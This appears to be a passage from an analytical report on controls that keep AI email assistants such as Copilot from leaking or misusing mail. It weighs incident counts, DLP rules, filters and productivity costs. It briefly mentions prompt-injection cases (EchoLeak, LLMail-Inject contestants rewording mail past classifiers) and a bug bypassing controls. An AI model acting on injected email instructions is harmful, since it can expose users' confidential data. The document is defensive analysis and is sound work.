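These reports establish that such failures happen in products people use, but not how often. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of requests that retrieved a confidential message, and none of the reports supplies one. The numerator is incomplete too. If an assistant handles *N* risky requests, fails on a share *f* of them, and outsiders learn of a share *d* of the failures, then

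expected number of reported failures = *N* × *f* × *d*.

The larger number of Copilot cases here can't show that Copilot is less safe than Gemini, because the count also depends on how many failures become public. For example, if an assistant fails 10 times a year and outsiders learn of half the cases, it has five reported failures. If another handles the same number of risky requests and fails 100 times, but few researchers study it and outsiders learn of only 2% of the cases, it has two. Copilot has many users and attracts repeated attention from researchers, including two investigations by the same team. Microsoft also sends its customers numbered advisories, which journalists can obtain. A smaller company might repair the same fault without telling anyone.

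The absence of known victims is also hard to interpret, because someone whose assistant leaks a document without any action from them may never notice. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak, because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records, while Cato would mostly depend on what others told it. But Microsoft has an interest in reassuring customers, and the strength of its evidence depends on which records it kept and searched.

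Incident databases can add errors. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists CW1226324 under the title *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary describes the result as "privacy breaches", which a reader could easily take to mean that people saw other people's mail. Microsoft denies that anyone did. A researcher who counted such entries would put CW1226324 in the same category as data theft by an outsider.

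All the cases here concern assistants that disclosed too much or used material they should not have used. Over-blocking is less likely to be reported, because users may not notice that the assistant has missed an email. Those who later find the email are more likely to complain to their IT department than to a security researcher. An organisation that relied on incident reports to choose its settings would see many reasons to make its filters stricter and almost none to relax them.

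## What existing controls cost in usefulness

Incident reports give an organisation reasons to tighten its filters, but tighter filters reduce the time the assistant saves. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of that time. It reports on a field experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The experiment followed 7,137 office workers for six months. A randomly chosen half received Copilot, and the rest kept their existing software.

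### About two hours a week

Before Dillon and colleagues' experiment with Copilot, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they report that people offered Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email (12%), and that those who used it saved about two hours (17%). In the May version, the saving was almost the same for everyone offered Copilot (1.3 hours) but was 3.6 hours for those who used it.

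The two versions seem to define a user differently. Many people with a licence hardly touched Copilot, so the researchers estimate the saving per user as

saving per user = saving per person offered Copilot / rise in the share of users that the offer caused.

The May version counted people as users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Its figures imply that the offer raised the share of users by 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). The revised figures imply a rise of 70 points (1.4 / 2), so the revised version probably counts lighter users too.

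The times come from software logs. A session began when a worker opened an email and ended once she had gone 15 minutes without opening another. Regular Copilot users replied to about as many threads as before, so they did not save time simply by ignoring their mail. But the researchers never saw the content of the messages and did not measure whether the replies got better or worse. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms.

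*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on over 6,000 workers at 56 of the firms, reports a much smaller saving of half an hour a week. That figure covers only time spent reading email, which may explain much of the difference.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the time saved depends on old messages, because Copilot in Outlook also summarises open threads, picks out messages that need a reply and drafts text from a prompt, and the logs don't separate these uses. It ended before Microsoft released its DLP rules for labelled and outside email, so the two hours saved are for an assistant without those rules.

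A rough calculation shows how quickly a filter could use up this saving. Suppose a user makes 100 requests a week and saves two hours in total, or *g* = 1.2 minutes per request. When a filter removes the message she needs, she saves nothing and spends *c* = 3 minutes finding it by hand. If this happens on a share *s* of her requests, the assistant stops saving time when (1 − *s*)*g* = *sc*, which gives

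*s* = *g* / (*g* + *c*) = 1.2 / 4.2, or about 29%.

A user would learn which questions fail and stop asking them. The assistant would then rarely leave her worse off, but it would save her no time on those questions.

### Five controls and their defaults

The table covers five controls that Microsoft sells or plans for Copilot and for Cowork, another of its AI assistants.

| Control | Default | What it protects against | What the user loses |
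|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content filter | On, though approved staff can switch it off | Abusive, violent or sexual text in answers | Summaries of abusive mail |
| Exclusion of outside email | Off | Strangers' instructions and false information | Everything that clients and partners wrote |
| Exclusion of labelled email | Off until an administrator sets a rule | Confidential text in answers and drafts | Answers based on labelled mail |
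| Blocking of prompts that contain sensitive data | Simulation only | Card numbers and similar data in prompts | Any answer to the prompt |
| Exclusion of unlabelled sensitive items from Cowork | Not yet released | Sensitive mail that nobody labelled | Answers based on anything classified as sensitive |

### When the job is to read abuse

Copilot's harmful-content filter covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, self-harm and what Microsoft calls "fairness concerns". A lawyer preparing a harassment case needs summaries of this kind of text. Microsoft therefore lets an administrator give selected staff a switch that turns the filter off. Its examples of suitable work are investigations, law enforcement, legal review, content moderation and social work.

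The filter is on at the start of every conversation, and a user can turn it off for the rest of that conversation. Microsoft says nobody can disable the defences against prompt injection, or the protections that cover copyright, biosecurity and images. This division makes sense for most of these jobs, because a lawyer may have to read threats but has no reason to let their sender direct her assistant. It suits a security investigator less well, because she may want the hostile instructions summarised as evidence.

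Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the switch affects agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on the user's behalf. According to the guidance for administrators, the default filters stay in place for agents, but according to the help page for users, the switch also works in Microsoft's agents.

The exception depends on a person's job, but anyone can receive abuse. Alice, for example, has a colleague's harassment complaint in her mailbox. If the filter blocks a summary of it, she can't turn the filter off unless an administrator has added her to the group, and Microsoft advises keeping the group small. She can still read the complaint herself.

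The switch also applies to the whole conversation, so a lawyer who turns the filter off to summarise threats also turns it off for any letter she drafts there. To keep the filter on for the letter, she has to remember to start a new conversation.

### Shutting out every outside sender

The DLP rule against outside email checks only the sender's domain and, as Asböck notes, not the content, so it excludes a client's signed order along with an attacker's message. But an outsider can't get past it by rewording a message, the way contestants got past the classifiers in LLMail-Inject. The rule would have excluded an email like the one in EchoLeak, as long as the software enforced it.

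The loss is severe for anyone who deals with clients. If Alice's firm turns the rule on, Copilot can't use Bob's question about the renewal, his acceptance of last year's price or anything else he has sent her. It can still use Alice's own replies, which often quote Bob, so some of his words may remain available. Hostile text may also remain available if a colleague has quoted or forwarded it. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) confirms that the rule does not affect email delivery, retention or legal searches.

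The rule also covers existing messages, so Alice loses years of correspondence on the day it takes effect. If she asked the same question about Bob's contract the day before and the day after, the second answer might draw only on her side of the exchange.

The rule also treats some colleagues as outsiders. Each organisation that uses Microsoft 365 has its own environment, called a tenant, and Microsoft lets up to five tenants form a linked group. A company might link its tenant with that of a firm it has bought. But the rule checks only the tenant's own list of domains, so it excludes mail from the other tenants in the group. Office 365 for IT Pros finds this surprising, since linking tenants is meant to establish trust between them.

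An administrator can reduce the loss of usefulness by applying the rule only to certain accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests executives, because attackers are likely to target them and a successful attack could do serious damage. But executives' mail from outside the organization may also be unusually valuable, so the rule could make the assistant lose more of its usefulness for them than for people who need the protection less.

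The rule has been in public preview since June 2026. On 6 November, Microsoft postponed its general release to June 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros had given late January 2027 as the release date and Asböck had given February, both of which fit Microsoft's earlier schedule. Even before the delay, Office 365 for IT Pros called the preview unusually long and guessed that Microsoft wanted time to measure how well the rule works and fix its problems.

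### Labelled mail, and sensitive mail without a label

The rule that excludes labelled email from Copilot takes effect only when an administrator creates a policy naming the labels. Microsoft (2025) does not require a paid Copilot licence for it, so cost is no reason to leave it off. The more widely an organisation applies those labels, the less useful Copilot becomes. Few people will notice if only board papers are labelled "Confidential", but if staff put the label on every contract, nobody can use Copilot to find out when a contract expires.

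Filters that keep an assistant from using email labeled "Confidential" could change how people label their mail. An employee who wants her assistant to use an email has a reason to choose a weaker label. The email would then lose any other protection the stronger label gave it, such as a limit on forwarding.

According to Microsoft (2025), when the DLP rule for prompts blocks a prompt, Copilot doesn't answer it or search the web or the user's mail. An accountant who pastes in a bank account number to find the matching invoice would get nothing. The ready-made version of this policy starts in simulation mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it.

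In a September roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) extends the label and prompt rules to Cowork. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), published on 3 December, Microsoft also plans to keep unlabeled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the preview and the general release will both come in January 2027, but the delay to the outside-email rule is a reason to treat that date with caution.

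The planned control would cover old, unlabelled mail, but its classifier would misclassify some messages. In a mailbox of 40,000 mostly harmless messages, each percentage point on the false positive rate would remove about 400 of them. Correct classifications can also remove mail the user needs. An email containing the user's salary is sensitive, but she may want the assistant to find the figure for a mortgage application.

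### Quarantine, and Gmail's coarser choice

Microsoft's Defender can quarantine a suspect email, which protects the user whichever assistant they use, even one that ignores DLP rules. But a wrongly quarantined message is missing from the inbox, whereas the user can still read a message that a DLP rule excludes from the assistant.

A quarantine filter needs a much lower false positive rate than a retrieval filter. The model judge in LLMail-Inject flagged 5.0% of ordinary Enron mail. If a quarantine filter had that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would have five of them held until somebody released them. If the same filter only kept messages out of Copilot's grounding data, the user would probably never miss most of those five. Quarantine at delivery also does nothing about hostile messages already in the archive.

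Gmail offers a coarser choice. A user can keep all her email from Gemini by leaving it out of the sources the assistant may search, but she then loses every answer that depends on it. She has more control than under Microsoft's DLP rules, which administrators set, but she can't exclude email from strangers while including email from clients.

### Telling the user that something is missing

A user who knows that an email is missing can look for it. Before July 2026, the wording of Copilot's notice depended on which DLP rule had acted, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that users could struggle to understand why content was unavailable. Copilot now shows one standard notice when a DLP rule has restricted some content, whether the rule concerns labels, prompts or outside email. The notice attributes the restriction to the organisation's policy so that users don't mistake it for a fault. *DLP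 for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a change in November that lets an organisation add a link to its own compliance page.

Two tests of the outside-email rule reported different results. In a test by Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot couldn't find a message from Google about payments, which the publication calls "invisible to Copilot". In Asböck's test in August, Copilot showed a notice that information had been restricted. Timing may explain the difference, because the standard restriction message was new that summer. The difference affects what a user does next. Alice might tell Bob that he never confirmed the price if Copilot found nothing, but she would check if she saw the restriction notice.

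A notice that content has been withheld can itself disclose something, which is the argument for withholding it silently. In the "Project Bunny" test by Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot's refusal confirmed that a matching email existed. In a user's own mailbox, such a refusal reveals nothing new, because the user could find the email with an ordinary search. In a shared mailbox or a badly configured document library, a notice could alert someone to a merger or a round of redundancies that they didn't know to search for. But that person already has permission to open the email or file, so hiding the notice would only make the mistake in the permissions harder to discover.

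Notices about restricted content lose their value when they appear often. If the outside-email rule applied to a salesperson, nearly every answer about a client could include the same notice, and she couldn't tell whether the withheld message was a newsletter or the client's final offer. A more useful notice would give the sender, the date and a link to each message. Ordinary software could add these after the model has finished, so the model would never read the withheld text. For suspected attacks, the notice should probably leave out the link and refer the user to the security team.

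Any notice must also stay out of the draft, since Bob should not learn that Alice's firm holds a confidential message about his contract. The notice only works if someone reads the screen, so an assistant that sends mail by itself would have to either stop and report the gap or send a reply that may be incomplete.

### Firms that postponed the assistant

Some organisations avoid the risk by not deploying the assistant. In CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), 66% of respondents said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that it could expose confidential data in SharePoint. CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security and infrastructure, 86% of them in the United States. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

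CoreView also sells a product for controlling access to SharePoint and promotes it in the press release. The survey's 66% figure combines delays and cancellations, so a firm that waited a month counts the same as one that gave up. The survey also concerns shared documents, where old links and excessive permissions let employees open files they shouldn't see. That problem hardly arises in a person's own mailbox. The figure is therefore weak evidence about fears over email, though a firm that postpones Copilot because of its documents also goes without the email assistant.

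Press coverage reported one of the other results imprecisely. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 73% of the organisations that delayed or cancelled deployments did so because AI could surface confidential information. CoreView's release instead gives 73% as the share of enterprises concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, so the figure measures concern rather than reasons for delay.

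Postponing Copilot can lose more working time than a strict filter would. If the saving of 1.4 hours a week per person offered Copilot still holds, a firm that keeps it from 1,000 employees for six months forgoes about 36,000 hours. If a filter removed a third of the saving but led the firm to start on time, the firm would still save about 24,000 hours over those six months. The survey doesn't show whether better email filters would have changed any firm's decision.

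### Strict or permissive by default

Much of the case for strict defaults is that wrongly blocking a message is easier to undo than leaking confidential information. If Copilot isn't allowed to use a message, Alice can usually open it herself, but she can't take back a confidential figure that has reached Bob.

Optional controls may also stay off because nobody has time to set them up. CoreView reports that 63% of organisations defer or limit reviews of who can access what because they take too long. Of the organisations that rated their security as "established" or "advanced", 54% lacked at least one basic control. CoreView sells products that address these problems, but its figures fit the common experience that administrators leave many default settings unchanged. Strict defaults therefore protect organisations that never decide which settings to use.

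One argument for permissive defaults is that a strict rule makes the assistant less useful to every user each week, while the attack or leak it prevents may never affect most of them. Users also can't switch off a rule their administrator has set, and they won't complain about over-blocking they don't notice.

Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the AI security company Zenity, objects to relying on restrictions for a different reason. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He argues that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious employees, but friction doesn't stop an agent from searching. He recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data, watching for misuse and responding quickly. Zenity has a commercial interest in this advice,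 but the CW1226324 fault supports his premise that restrictions fail.

Monitoring works better inside an organisation than across its boundary. If an employee's assistant shows her a redundancy plan, the firm can revoke her access and speak to her. An alert after a reply has gone to a client can't prevent that disclosure, although it can prevent a second one. An email assistant therefore still needs some check before it sends a reply, even if its owner accepts Bargury's argument about search.

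Some invented numbers show how the balance can change from one group of users to another. Suppose the outside-email rule costs a user 30 minutes a week, or 23 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. At €40 an hour, that is €920. If a successful attack would cost the firm €1 million, the rule pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack through that user's mailbox by more than

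920 / 1,000,000 = 0.092%, or about one in 1,100.

That rate of successful attacks is easy to believe for a finance director whom attackers single out, but much harder to believe for several thousand ordinary employees, because it would mean several successful attacks a year at one firm. This favours applying the rule to selected accounts. It also fits Microsoft's current defaults: the harmful-content filter is on for everyone and makes the assistant only slightly less useful to most people, while the outside-email rule is off and would make it much less useful to many. The calculation leaves out attacks that start in an ordinary mailbox and spread, and counting them would strengthen the case for applying the rule more widely.

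### Measurements that nobody has published

Every figure in that calculation is a guess, because none of the sources on these controls reports how much they reduce the assistant's usefulness. Xiao's re-test of DonkeyRail counted the legitimate tasks that a filter would have blocked, but it used synthetic mail and a filter that compares texts. The equivalent measure for the outside-email rule would be the share of real requests whose best answer was in an excluded message.

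Simulation mode could help show how much a rule reduces an assistant's usefulness. Before enforcing the rule, an administrator could count how many requests it would have affected and ask a sample of users whether the affected messages had mattered. Microsoft included simulation when it released its general rule for labelled content in the summer of 2025, but the preview of the email version lacked it.

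A randomised test would be more convincing. An organisation could turn a rule on for half of its Copilot users, chosen at random, and compare their time on email with that of the others, but it would need a large sample. In the May version of the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, which had data from 6,441 workers, the standard error for the effect of offering Copilot on email time was 0.19 hours a week. By the usual convention (80% power at the 5% significance level), a study can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 32 minutes a week. Detecting a loss of 15 minutes would take about four and a half times as many workers, or roughly 29,000. Microsoft could run a test that large across many customers, but few other companies could.

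Time spent on email would also be an incomplete measure. A worker whose assistant omits Bob's last message may finish her reply sooner, and the logs would record that as time saved. The test would need to measure a second outcome, such as how often people have to send a correction or answer the same question twice.
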